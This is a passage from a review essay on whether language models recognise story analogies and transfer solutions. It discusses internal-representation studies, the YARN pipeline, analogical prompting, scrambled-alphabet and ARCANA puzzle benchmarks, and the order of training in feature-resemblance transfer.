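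The materials don't allow such a firm conclusion. StoryAnalogy's correct answers share few characters and objects with the query story, while its distractors share many nouns. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting only whether the second story repeated the first one's nouns. The random stories that Lee and colleagues removed would have been a good control, since they share neither nouns nor structure with the query. If the probe had grouped them with the analogies, it would have been detecting vocabulary. ARN has near and far stories among both its correct and incorrect answers, so this shortcut fails there, and the probes on ARN found little or nothing.

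Their other measure, the Mutual Alignment Score (MAS), is harder to explain by vocabulary. It compares every token of one story with every token of the other, using the model's internal representations at a given layer. Two tokens form a mutual match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The score is the number of mutual matches divided by the length of the shorter story, so 6 matches between stories of 12 and 15 tokens give 0.5. In one pair, the model aligned "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

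When the model answered correctly, the query story aligned better with the analogy than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. Repeated nouns should make the distractor align better, so the result for correct answers is evidence that alignment reflects more than shared words.

The alignment may reflect grammar. Khojasteh and colleagues cite a question in which a judge "made a sentence for the crime" and, in the correct answer, a doctor "made a diagnosis of the disease". The words line up because the sentences have the same form, and a reader could match them without considering what caused what. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether changing the alignment changes the model's answers, so the alignment could accompany correct answers without causing them.

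### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues intervened in the models' activity on word analogies, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" (George Orwell). They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts, and dropped those it could answer without the first pair. Errors were therefore more likely to reflect a failure of analogy than a gap in knowledge.

They first blocked the final token from using particular earlier words. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers lowered accuracy. They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts the numbers for one word into a different prompt so that the model describes in words what those numbers contain. Facts about the individual people and books were present whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation, "author of", was present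 much less often when the model answered wrongly.

To test whether the models failed only because they didn't find the relation, the researchers replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from one the model had solved. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. In the analogies that still failed, they copied the model's internal activations for the second term, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as", which links the two halves. This corrected 26% to 38% of the remaining errors. Together, the two changes corrected 50% to 62% of the original errors.

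Lee and colleagues infer that models often find a relation but fail to apply it to the new case, whereas people mostly struggle to find the relation. The second figure is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from whichever combination of layers worked best, and the test used only three relations. Stories also have several connected relations to carry over, while a word analogy has only one.

### Abstract representations that do not drive the answer

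A model could also contain an abstract representation without relying on it. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for such representations in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Their prompts gave a few solved examples, such as hot → cold and big → small, followed by a new word, so the model had to infer the relation.

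They located attention heads in two ways. In activation patching, they scrambled the examples, inserted one head's output from an intact prompt and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The summed outputs of the heads with the largest effect form a function vector. In representational similarity analysis, they checked whether a head gave similar outputs for prompts with the same relation, even when one was in English, one in French and one multiple-choice. The summed outputs of the heads that scored highest on this test form a concept vector.

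Function vectors mixed the relation with the question format. The vectors for multiple-choice questions about opposites were more similar to those for multiple-choice questions about categories than to those for open questions about opposites. Concept vectors mostly grouped by relation, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors could also represent the right relation when the model gave the wrong answer.

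The researchers found no such stable representation of "previous" and "next". On a scale of agreement with the relation, the best head for these concepts scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words. The 70-billion-parameter model still named the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, 98% of the time. When it had to apply "next" to strings of letters, its accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to 0% with a heavily scrambled one. These results are consistent with the model having memorized particular lists instead of learning a general concept. However, the researchers searched only for linear representations, so the model may store the concept in a nonlinear form.

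Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the work to seven relations and added two Qwen 2.5 models. One of the relations, cause to effect (rain → wet), is similar to the links between events in a story. In all four models, the five attention heads that most influenced the answer did not overlap with the five that best represented the relation. The top 20 heads on each measure had at most four in common.

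An experiment with a deliberately ambiguous prompt illustrates the difference. The prompt mixed English opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added a vector for opposites to the model's activations.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Concept vector | Function vector |
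|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet" +49 points | "sweet" +56 points |
| French, open question | "sweet" +54 points | beginnings of French words, up to +31 points |
| English, multiple choice | "sweet" +35 points | an opening bracket, +53 points |

The concept vector raised the probability of the same word whichever prompts it came from, while the function vector carried over the format of its source prompts. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and hardly any when the prompt did not already suggest the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models may solve analogies mainly in ways that depend on the format, although they also form more abstract representations.

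That would help explain why changing the prompt can alter a model's choice between the same two stories. Neither study used stories, though, and "opposite of" is a much simpler pattern than "patient work brings a reward". This work has not produced an equivalent of a concept vector for a plot.

The closest causal evidence about stories concerns how story-like a text is, not analogy. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, searched three open models for features that become more active as text becomes more story-like. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 1,211, about 0.1% of those available. Switching these off made the model worse at predicting the next word, and the damage grew with how story-like the text was (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random features). It also hurt story completion more than switching off random features did.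 Some of the features seem to respond mainly to punctuation. The same method could test analogy by switching off whatever aligns two stories and checking whether the model then picks the wrong match.

### Building the structure outside the model

Khojasteh and colleagues' system, YARN, makes a story's structure explicit so that researchers can inspect it. A language model breaks each story into short event phrases, puts them in chronological order and redescribes them at four levels. A conventional program then matches the redescribed events. YARN described four of the seven events in ARN's story about overworked Johnny as follows:

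| Level | He has too many projects | He feels stressed | He works hard | His boss offers him a raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | tasks workload | emotion stress | work dedication | work reward |
| Evaluative | struggle | struggle | effort | gain |
| Narrative arc | main event | challenge | action | conclusion |
| Stage | work overload | stress from workload | persistent effort and completion | reward for dedication |

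The conceptual level gives the event's general meaning. The evaluative level uses nine labels to classify each event as a state, an action or an outcome, and as good, bad or neutral for the main character. An outcome results from earlier events and a state does not, so this is the level that includes causal information. The narrative arc assigns each event to one of five parts of a story, and the stage level gives a single description to all the events in one part. A more general version of the stage level reduces the whole story to one phrase.

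To compare two stories, the program takes two events from each and turns their descriptions into embeddings. It then averages the similarity between the stories' first events and the similarity between their second events. It can also include the similarity of their evaluative or narrative-arc labels in the average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program compares the promoted clerk's work and promotion with the gardener's care and harvest. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.5, the average score is 0.55. The dismissed clerk's work and dismissal might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60, so the wrong story scores higher. Adding the labels reverses the ranking. Effort matches effort (1.0) in both comparisons, but gain matches gain (1.0) for the gardener and loss (0.4) for the dismissed clerk. The gardener's score becomes (0.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 = 0.78, and the dismissed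 clerk's becomes (0.9 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.4)/4 = 0.65.

The program builds a complete mapping greedily, starting with the highest-scoring match and going down the list, adding every match that does not give an event two partners. It repeats this from a few of the best starting points and keeps the mapping with the highest total. It then chooses the candidate whose mapping has the higher total.

This procedure is looser than the one Gentner's theory describes. Each score averages two separate comparisons of events, without checking that the first event causes the second in both stories. The total is also a plain sum, so a candidate with more events can score higher even if each match is poor.

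### What the abstractions changed

Khojasteh and colleagues ran YARN with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B writing the descriptions. For comparison, they gave the same models the extracted events and asked them to match the stories directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | StoryAnalogy, four options | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |
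| Qwen, plain prompt to match events | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| Qwen, step-by-step prompt to match events | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| Qwen, YARN without abstraction | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen, YARN with conceptual level | 41 | 67 | 46 |
| Qwen, YARN with conceptual and evaluative levels | 46 | 63 | 47 |
| Llama, step-by-step prompt to match events | 28 | 75 | 41 |
| Llama, YARN without abstraction | 16 | 66 | 20 |
| Llama, YARN with conceptual and evaluative levels | 45 | 62 | 45 |

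Without abstraction, the mapping program scored far below chance on far analogies because embeddings of raw event phrases mostly reflect surface content. Abstraction raised Qwen's score on these analogies from 24% to 47%, still slightly below chance. The plain prompt's 52% is no better than chance either, since the margin of error on 548 questions is about 4 points. The abstractions removed most of the program's bias toward superficially similar stories but did not give it a reliable way to find the right one.

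On StoryAnalogy, abstraction raised Qwen's score from 17% to 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. That was 5 points above the best prompt for matching events, but only about seven questions better than the 44% Qwen scored when Khojasteh and colleagues asked about the stories' messages without breaking the stories into events. On ARN, asking about messages did far better than YARN on near analogies and about as well on far ones. The strongest evidence for YARN comes from Llama, which scored 45% on StoryAnalogy with YARN and 28% with the step-by-step prompt.

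The best level of abstraction for the description depended on the question. Near analogies benefited from keeping detail, such as "work reward" instead of "reward". In ARN's hardest partition, where a far analogy competes with a near distractor, the most general conceptual labels did best, but they reached only 41% with Qwen and 42% with Llama.

Reducing each story to one phrase was the only approach that raised Qwen above chance in all four partitions. This suits ARN well because a one-phrase summary is close to the proverb that defines its right answers. The program then has no events to align, so the "mapping" only compares two phrases.

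### Where the pipeline fails

Khojasteh and colleagues traced the errors back through the steps. Extraction usually worked, but the model sometimes left out an event, stated one twice, or invented one. It also changed who did what. In one story a neighbor had just graduated, but the model attributed the graduation to a worker.

The model had more trouble with abstraction. It often stayed too close to the wording. For example, it turned "Their second anniversary is tomorrow" into "relationship-anniversary", although the anniversary is the story's happy ending. It described Lily's joke as "message speech", which misses that she was using humor to get through a difficulty. It also often confused states with outcomes. A torn jacket is an outcome if something earlier in the story tore it, and a state if it was already torn when the story began.

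The mapping step went wrong even when the descriptions were good, because the embeddings placed "reward for hard work" close to "rejection after hard work". A one-to-one mapping of similar events also cannot handle the ARN pairs that teach the same lesson through opposite examples. Khojasteh and colleagues don't count how often each kind of error occurred, so their analysis shows where the system can fail but not which step causes the most errors.

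#### Abstraction or mapping

In the ablations, better descriptions raised scores by 20 points or more on the harder tests, with the mapping program unchanged. This suggests that abstraction is the bottleneck, but part of the gain may have come from making up for a weak comparison method. The program compares descriptions by their embeddings, which are poor at distinguishing a reward from a rejection.

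Preliminary experiments with other ways of comparing stories point in that direction. Khojasteh and colleagues tried natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. This method scored about 60% on ARN's hardest partition, compared with 41% for the best conceptual labels. On StoryAnalogy, comparing graphs of what each sentence means scored about 60%, compared with 46% for YARN, though the researchers suspect that the graphs captured the similar grammar of the right answers. The graphs did less well on ARN, where it was hard to derive a story's general point from them.

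Changing either step therefore improved the results, and these experiments don't show which matters more. A cleaner test would run the same mapping program on abstractions written by people. If the scores stayed low, the problem would be in the mapping. There is some reason to expect higher scores, because the Structure-Mapping Engine ranks analogies much as people do when it starts from good descriptions. However, unlike YARN, it compares relations between events.

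All of YARN's results come from models with 8 billion parameters, which often misread causes when labeling events. Khojasteh and colleagues did not test the pipeline with a model as strong as GPT-5.2, which ranked ARN stories well without external structure. Such a model would probably write better abstractions, but it might also have less need for a separate program to compare them.

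## Whether models carry a solution into a new domain

A reader can see that two stories match, such as the gardener's and the promoted clerk's, without using either to solve a problem. Transfer means using one of them to solve a problem. Researchers have mostly used puzzles to test transfer in models, because puzzles have definite answers, but one small trial used Gick and Holyoak's story of the general and the fortress.

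### GPT-3 and the tumor problem

After their story-choice test, Webb and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3 the tumor problem. They describe this as a preliminary, qualitative evaluation, so they report what GPT-3 answered but not how often it succeeded.

When given the problem alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source directly into the tumor. When the prompt included the story of the general first, it proposed the converging rays. When the researchers asked about the analogy, it also matched the general with the doctor, the dictator with the tumor and the army with the rays. Source stories from a different study led to similar results.

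The researchers then added two unrelated stories to the prompt alongside the one about the general, and GPT-3 went back to proposing that the tumor be injected. When they told it to consider the earlier stories, it identified the general's story as the relevant one and found the converging-rays solution. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students had also needed a hint. GPT-3 can't have failed because it forgot the story, since all three stories were in the prompt.

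GPT-3's training data may also have contained the answer, because psychologists have written about the fortress story and the tumor problem together since 1980. The general's story could then have led GPT-3 to reproduce the answer from those texts instead of deriving it from the story. The results with other source stories are some evidence against this explanation, but a new problem would have been a better test.

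GPT-3 failed on a problem from a study of children. The task is to move gumballs from one bowl to another that is out of reach, using objects such as a posterboard, a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children who had first heard a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles were more likely to find a solution like the genie's. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate plans with no workable way of getting the gumballs across. When the researchers asked for the analogy, it identified all the main correspondences between the story and the problem, but it couldn't turn them into a solution.

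Webb and colleagues blame GPT-3's weak grasp of physical objects rather than its ability to map one story onto another, and add that the children had the real objects to handle. People also struggle to transfer solutions in other domains. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) cites a study by Novick and Holyoak in which people got explicit hints about which numbers in two mathematics problems corresponded, but still transferred the procedure surprisingly rarely. Transfer therefore requires both seeing the correspondences and knowing enough about the new domain to make the solution work there.

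### Models that write their own examples

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes analogical prompting, a method in which the model supplies its own worked examples. The prompt states a problem and asks the model to recall a few relevant problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the original problem, all in a single answer.

In one problem, an airplane's six crew members receive three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing colored balls or marbles from a container. It then multiplied 3/6 by 2/5 and correctly answered 1/5. This is a far analogy because the subjects have little in common, although both kinds of problem involve drawing several times without replacement.

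The table shows GPT-3.5's percentage of correct answers. GSM8K contains elementary word problems, MATH contains high-school competition problems, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests. The last two rows are reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

| | Question alone | "Think step by step" | Fixed solved examples | Examples the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
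| MATH | 33.0 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| Codeforces, one attempt | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Sorting words | 66.8 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| Working out when someone was free during a day | 40.4 | 44.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Yasunaga and colleagues report an average gain of about 4 points across their tasks and models. The method depends on the model writing good examples. On GSM8K, one of the stronger GPT-3 versions scored 61% with its own examples and 57% with similar problems retrieved from a solved set, while an older, weaker version scored 9% with its own examples and 11% with retrieved problems.

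On the programming problems, models sometimes wrote examples based on surface similarity. When asked where to split a sequence of 1s and 2s so that both parts have the same product, for instance, they tended to write examples about palindromes, sequences that read the same in both directions. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore asked the models to write a short tutorial on the core concept before the examples. GPT-3.5 then wrote about running products, which the problem requires, and its score on Codeforces rose from 13% to 15%. The tutorial seems to serve as a schema, since it states the general method before the model writes examples.

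To see where the method went wrong, the researchers read 50 problems that GPT-3.5 had solved and 50 that it had missed. Its examples were relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems and 28 of the missed ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In 12 of the missed problems, the model had good examples but couldn't apply them to the new problem, often because the new one was harder. In 8 others, it followed an example too closely.

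### Whether the examples need to be relevant

If models reason by analogy from these examples, irrelevant examples should help less than relevant ones. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relevant or Random* by changing a few words in the prompt, so that GPT-3.5 had to recall random problems, problems that were "N/A" (not applicable) to the original, or biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

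| Examples that GPT-3.5 wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "N/A" | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples gave the best results on the BIG-Bench tasks but the worst on both sets of mathematics problems. The model had followed its instructions, since its relevant examples were much closer in meaning to the original problem than its biology questions were. Two Llama models showed the same pattern on GSM8K.

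Qin and colleagues suggest that relevant examples lead to lower scores because they are harder, so the model makes more mistakes in solving them. They checked 50 examples of each type that GPT-3.5 had written for MATH and found that it had correctly solved 62% of the relevant ones, 72% of the "N/A" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems. When they put GPT-4's mostly correct answers into the examples, scores rose for every type. They conclude that scores depend on the accuracy of the examples, not their relevance.

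Their results don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. With GPT-4's answers in the examples, GPT-3.5 scored 44.4% on MATH with relevant examples, 41.2% with "N/A" ones and 40.0% with random ones. This reversed the earlier order, although differences of 3 or 4 points could be chance on about 500 problems. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 75% with all three types. Relevance may therefore help on harder mathematics when the examples are correct, and wrong examples may cancel the benefit.

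The accuracy of the examples can't be the whole explanation either. When Qin and colleagues replaced the answers in the examples with random numbers, GPT-3.5's scores fell by only 1 to 4 points. Much of the examples' effect may come from showing the model how to set out its reasoning, which a question about photosynthesis can also do. The study also had no condition without examples, so we can't tell from it whether the irrelevant ones helped at all. In Yasunaga's study, GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% on GSM8K from the question alone, nearly the same as its score in Qin's study after writing examples about biology.

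Neither study is therefore strong evidence that models transfer solutions from one problem to another. GPT-3.5 might have solved the airline meals problem without using the marble example, even though the result looks like transfer.

### The same rule in an unfamiliar alphabet

Another way to test transfer is to keep the rule and change what it applies to. Douglas Hofstadter introduced puzzles of this kind in the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

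Webb and colleagues included puzzles in which a rule shown with letters must be applied to words. If p q r changes to p q s, then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on these, although its scores varied with the type of rule. But it had already learned the order of temperatures and the order of the alphabet, so the test did not show whether it could apply the rule to an unfamiliar order.

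#### Scrambled letters and symbols

Lewis and Mitchell tested whether models carry a solution into a new domain by inventing alphabets. Some were the ordinary alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved. For example, exchanging b and u gave an alphabet that began a u c d e. Others used symbols in a made-up order. The prompt always stated the alphabet. They gave problems based on these alphabets to three GPT models and to 263 people online, each of whom solved 14.

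People solved 75% of the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets. GPT-3 solved 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar. The gap narrowed on problems that needed an extra step, such as applying the rule to i i j j k k l l, where every letter appears twice. People solved 36% of these problems, and the models solved between 18% and 33%.

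Results on a second set of puzzles suggest that the difficulty is in using an unfamiliar order, and that new symbols alone cause little trouble. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of digits with one empty cell. Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols that had no order, so they left out the puzzles in which digits increase or decrease. GPT-4 scored 79%, compared with 81% on the digits. When they kept the digits but moved the empty cell away from the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine positions, so it understood the layout, but it had perhaps learned to complete such patterns only at the end.

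Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled alphabets test counting, and that GPT-4 matched people when it could write and run code. They also found that about 46% of GPT-4's errors when using code followed a valid alternative rule, similar to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. For example, replacing the last letter of i j k l with e, because the example ended in e, follows a valid but less abstract rule.

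However, the two conditions differed in more than the use of code. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only its answer. With code, it usually reasoned at length in writing first, and the researchers asked again whenever it gave no definite answer. They also marked only 120 problems with code, compared with 600 without. The improvement could therefore come from the written reasoning as well as from the counting.

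#### Children, adults and models

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compared four models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. The models and people all attempted five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then puzzles with the same five rules in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols (\* @ % ! and so on). The children were told that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

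| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the familiar alphabet but much worse with symbols. The children did no worse with symbols, although they were not experts at the original puzzles. The models also had the advantage of a worked example that people didn't see, and each prompt included their earlier answers, so they could have detected that the rules were repeating.

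Stevenson and colleagues checked whether the models knew the order of the new alphabets by asking which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about as well with symbols as with letters, yet its score on the puzzles fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o handled the Greek alphabet well in this check but did worse on the Greek puzzles. For these two models, not knowing the order doesn't explain the whole drop. Llama had difficulty with symbols in both tasks, so its main problem may be counting along an unfamiliar list.

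The models could write only ten tokens, which left no space for reasoning, so the comparison tested their immediate answers. The children and adults had time to look along the list, and many of them probably did.

#### Newer models on the scrambled alphabet

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 problems each from Webb's scrambled-alphabet test. Half the problems used neighboring letters, and half used letters two places apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

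| | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People, from Webb and colleagues | | 51.5 |

GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes, and four of the five models beat the average of the 97 people Webb and colleagues had tested on the harder problems. GPT-4 had scored 22% without code, but the strongest models can now apply a rule to a scrambled alphabet. More time to reason seems to help, since GPT-5.4 scored 89% on neighboring letters at its lowest effort setting and 99% at its highest. But GLM-5.3, the slowest model at about 64 seconds a problem, was also the least accurate.

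Scores vary widely between rules, so a model can average 63% or 85% and still almost never apply some rules to a new alphabet. In one type of problem, the solver has to correct a wrong letter in a sequence. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8 solved 3% of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7%, and Kimi-K3, which did well overall, solved 48%.

Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, the one that Webb and colleagues printed in their reply. The later models may have been trained on it and on problems of the same kind. Generating a new alphabet for every problem would be easy, and a high score on those problems would be better evidence of transfer.

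### Objects and phenomena as grid puzzles

Letter-string tests change the symbols, but the new domain is almost as abstract as the old one. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses analogies between domains that are further apart. Its 200 puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules in ARCANA come from real objects and phenomena, such as pulleys, candles, tides and cats.

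In one puzzle, teal cells represent ice, red cells hot water and blue cells cold water. Ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the ice and hot water then become the same number of blue cells. Melting ice explains the whole change, but the puzzle has no reference to ice, so the solver has to recall how ice melts as well as apply the analogy.

Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, and at least six people attempted each puzzle. Each person had one attempt per puzzle, while the models had up to 12, across versions with and without images and with different prompts. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. One of the researchers marked all the answers by hand and reported scores with and without allowance for small slips, such as one wrong cell that didn't affect the rule.

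| | Exactly right | Allowing small slips |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2 | 43.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

The table understates the gap between people and models. With three attempts at the text version, GPT-5.2 got only 38% exactly right. But the researchers left each model at its default reasoning setting, so a model that reasons little by default could have scored well below its best. That might explain some of Claude's very low score. Drawing the answer exactly is also a separate skill from finding the rule. Gemini's score rose 14 points when the scoring allowed for slips, so it often had the right rule but drew a cell or two wrong.

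Chen and colleagues asked solvers to name the object or process they had in mind. People who named a suitable one were more likely to draw the right grid, but the association was only moderate (a correlation of 0.39). Some people saw the analogy but drew the grid wrong, and others found the rule without the analogy. One puzzle represents Kepler's second law, by which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver could complete it without thinking of planets, by noticing that the purple area stays the same size, but only one of six people solved it.

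The best evidence that analogy matters for models comes from the pulley puzzles. Gemini named a suitable object in all of them and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none. But the 200 puzzles cover 35 concepts, so probably only a handful are about pulleys, and the researchers picked out this group because the contrast was so clear.

The researchers also built a system, ConceptSIR, that separates finding the analogy from applying it. Gemini 3 Pro proposes objects or processes that the grids might represent and moves from each to related ideas. GPT-5.2 writes a program for each idea, and the system runs the programs on the examples and revises those that fail. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles, in a sample that favored puzzles models had found hard. The result suggests that a wider search for analogies helps, but running and correcting programs would help even without better analogies,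 and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

### Transfer from facts in the training data

In all these tests, the model either reads everything it needs in one prompt or recalls it while answering. Webb and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 kept nothing from the general's story once they cleared it from the prompt, and it went back to suggesting an injection into the tumor. To learn from one case and use it much later, a model would have to store the lesson in its parameters through training.

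Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied when training makes this possible, using a much simpler kind of analogy. If two things share one property, and one of them has a second property, the model should infer that the other has it too. In one of their examples, the training text includes these facts:

- A chair is used for resting.
- A sofa is used for resting.
- A sofa is furniture.

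The test is whether the model concludes that a chair is furniture, which the training text never states. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers analyzed a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer that combines the words of a prompt and one that predicts the answer. They assumed that the representations of different words start out unrelated, and that the initial parameters and the learning rate are small.

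Under these conditions, they proved that whether the model makes the inference depends on the order of training. It always does if it learns all three kinds of fact together, with the facts about resting repeated often enough. It also does if it first learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting, and only later that a sofa is furniture. It fails if it first learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and only later that a sofa is for resting. Its error rate on N such pairs is then 1 − 1/N, the same as guessing, even though it has learned every fact in the training text.

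Whether a model applies what it learns about a sofa to a chair depends on how similar its internal representations of "sofa" and "chair" are. Learning that both lead to the same answer, "resting", pushes their representations together until their cosine similarity is nearly 1. Anything the model then learns about the sofa also applies to the chair, because the later layer hardly distinguishes them. If the model learns that a sofa is furniture while the two representations are still unrelated, with a cosine similarity near 0, the lesson applies only to the sofa.

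The proof partly assumes its result, because it freezes the first layer before the last stage of training, when the representations might otherwise have moved together. The experiments don't depend on this assumption. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the ordinary way on artificial facts, then trained three larger models further on facts in plain English. The table shows how often each model made the inference.

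| | All facts together | Category last | Shared use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Every model did worst when it learned the shared use last. The larger models still succeeded a third to a half of the time in that order, perhaps because they already knew that chairs are furniture. Using real facts is a weakness, since some of the apparent transfer may come from earlier knowledge.

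When one fact leads from a to b and another from b to c, the small transformer could get from a to c only if the training text also contained examples linking b to itself. Otherwise, it didn't connect b as an answer with b as a starting point. Adding these examples raised the rate at which GPT-2 made the connection from 0% to 99.7%.

The theory deals with single properties of single things, whereas a story's structure consists of connected relations, and Gentner distinguished analogy from the sharing of attributes. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition can cover relations as well if each pair of things counts as one entity, but their experiments don't test this with stories. The transfer also happens whether or not the conclusion is true. A model that learned in the right order that a meadow is for resting would conclude that a meadow is furniture. If large models generalize in this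 way, they should carry over lessons most easily between things that they already represent as alike, so they would first need some reason to represent the gardener and the clerk as alike.

### Whether story choice predicts transfer

No published study appears to have compared the same models' scores on choosing analogous stories with their scores on using such stories to solve problems. The evidence comes from studies that measured the two abilities separately or measured one of them only loosely.

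Webb and colleagues tested a single model, GPT-3, on both recognizing analogies and using them. It chose the right story in 67% of the far comparisons, which was not clearly better than guessing, but it used the general's story to solve the tumor problem. It also correctly described the analogy between the genie story and the gumball problem but couldn't use it. These few cases point in opposite directions.

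Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on both stories and letter strings but did not relate the results. On the far story comparisons, GPT-4 scored 86% and the people they recruited scored 78%. On the simplest letter strings, GPT-4 scored 45% and people scored 75%. So a model can match people at choosing stories and still fail to carry a simple rule into an unfamiliar alphabet. Unlike the story comparisons, though, the letter strings require the solver to keep track of an order.

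Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranked ARN stories equally well in McGovern and colleagues' study, but GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the ARCANA puzzles and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7%. If the ability to rank stories determined transfer, their ARCANA scores should have been much closer. But the studies used different prompts and settings, and ARCANA also requires a model to read and draw grids, so some of the gap probably has nothing to do with analogy.

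Choosing the right story is probably only loosely connected to solving a problem in a new domain. A solver who can't tell which past case has the right structure is unlikely to pick a useful one, so skill at choosing stories should help when there are several cases to choose from. But the solver then has to apply the relation to new objects, and Lee and colleagues found that models often failed at this even when they had represented the relation. The new domain may also require other skills, such as physical reasoning for the gumballs or accurate drawing for the grids.

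A direct test of whether story choice predicts transfer would need new problems that models can't solve without help, each paired with an analogous story that contains the key to the solution. Several models would attempt each problem with the analogous story, with a near distractor and with no story. They would also choose, in a separate task, which of the two stories matched the problem. If story choice predicts transfer, the analogous story should help most on the problems where a model chose correctly. The tumor problem is no longer suitable because a current model probably knows the answer before it reads the story about the general.
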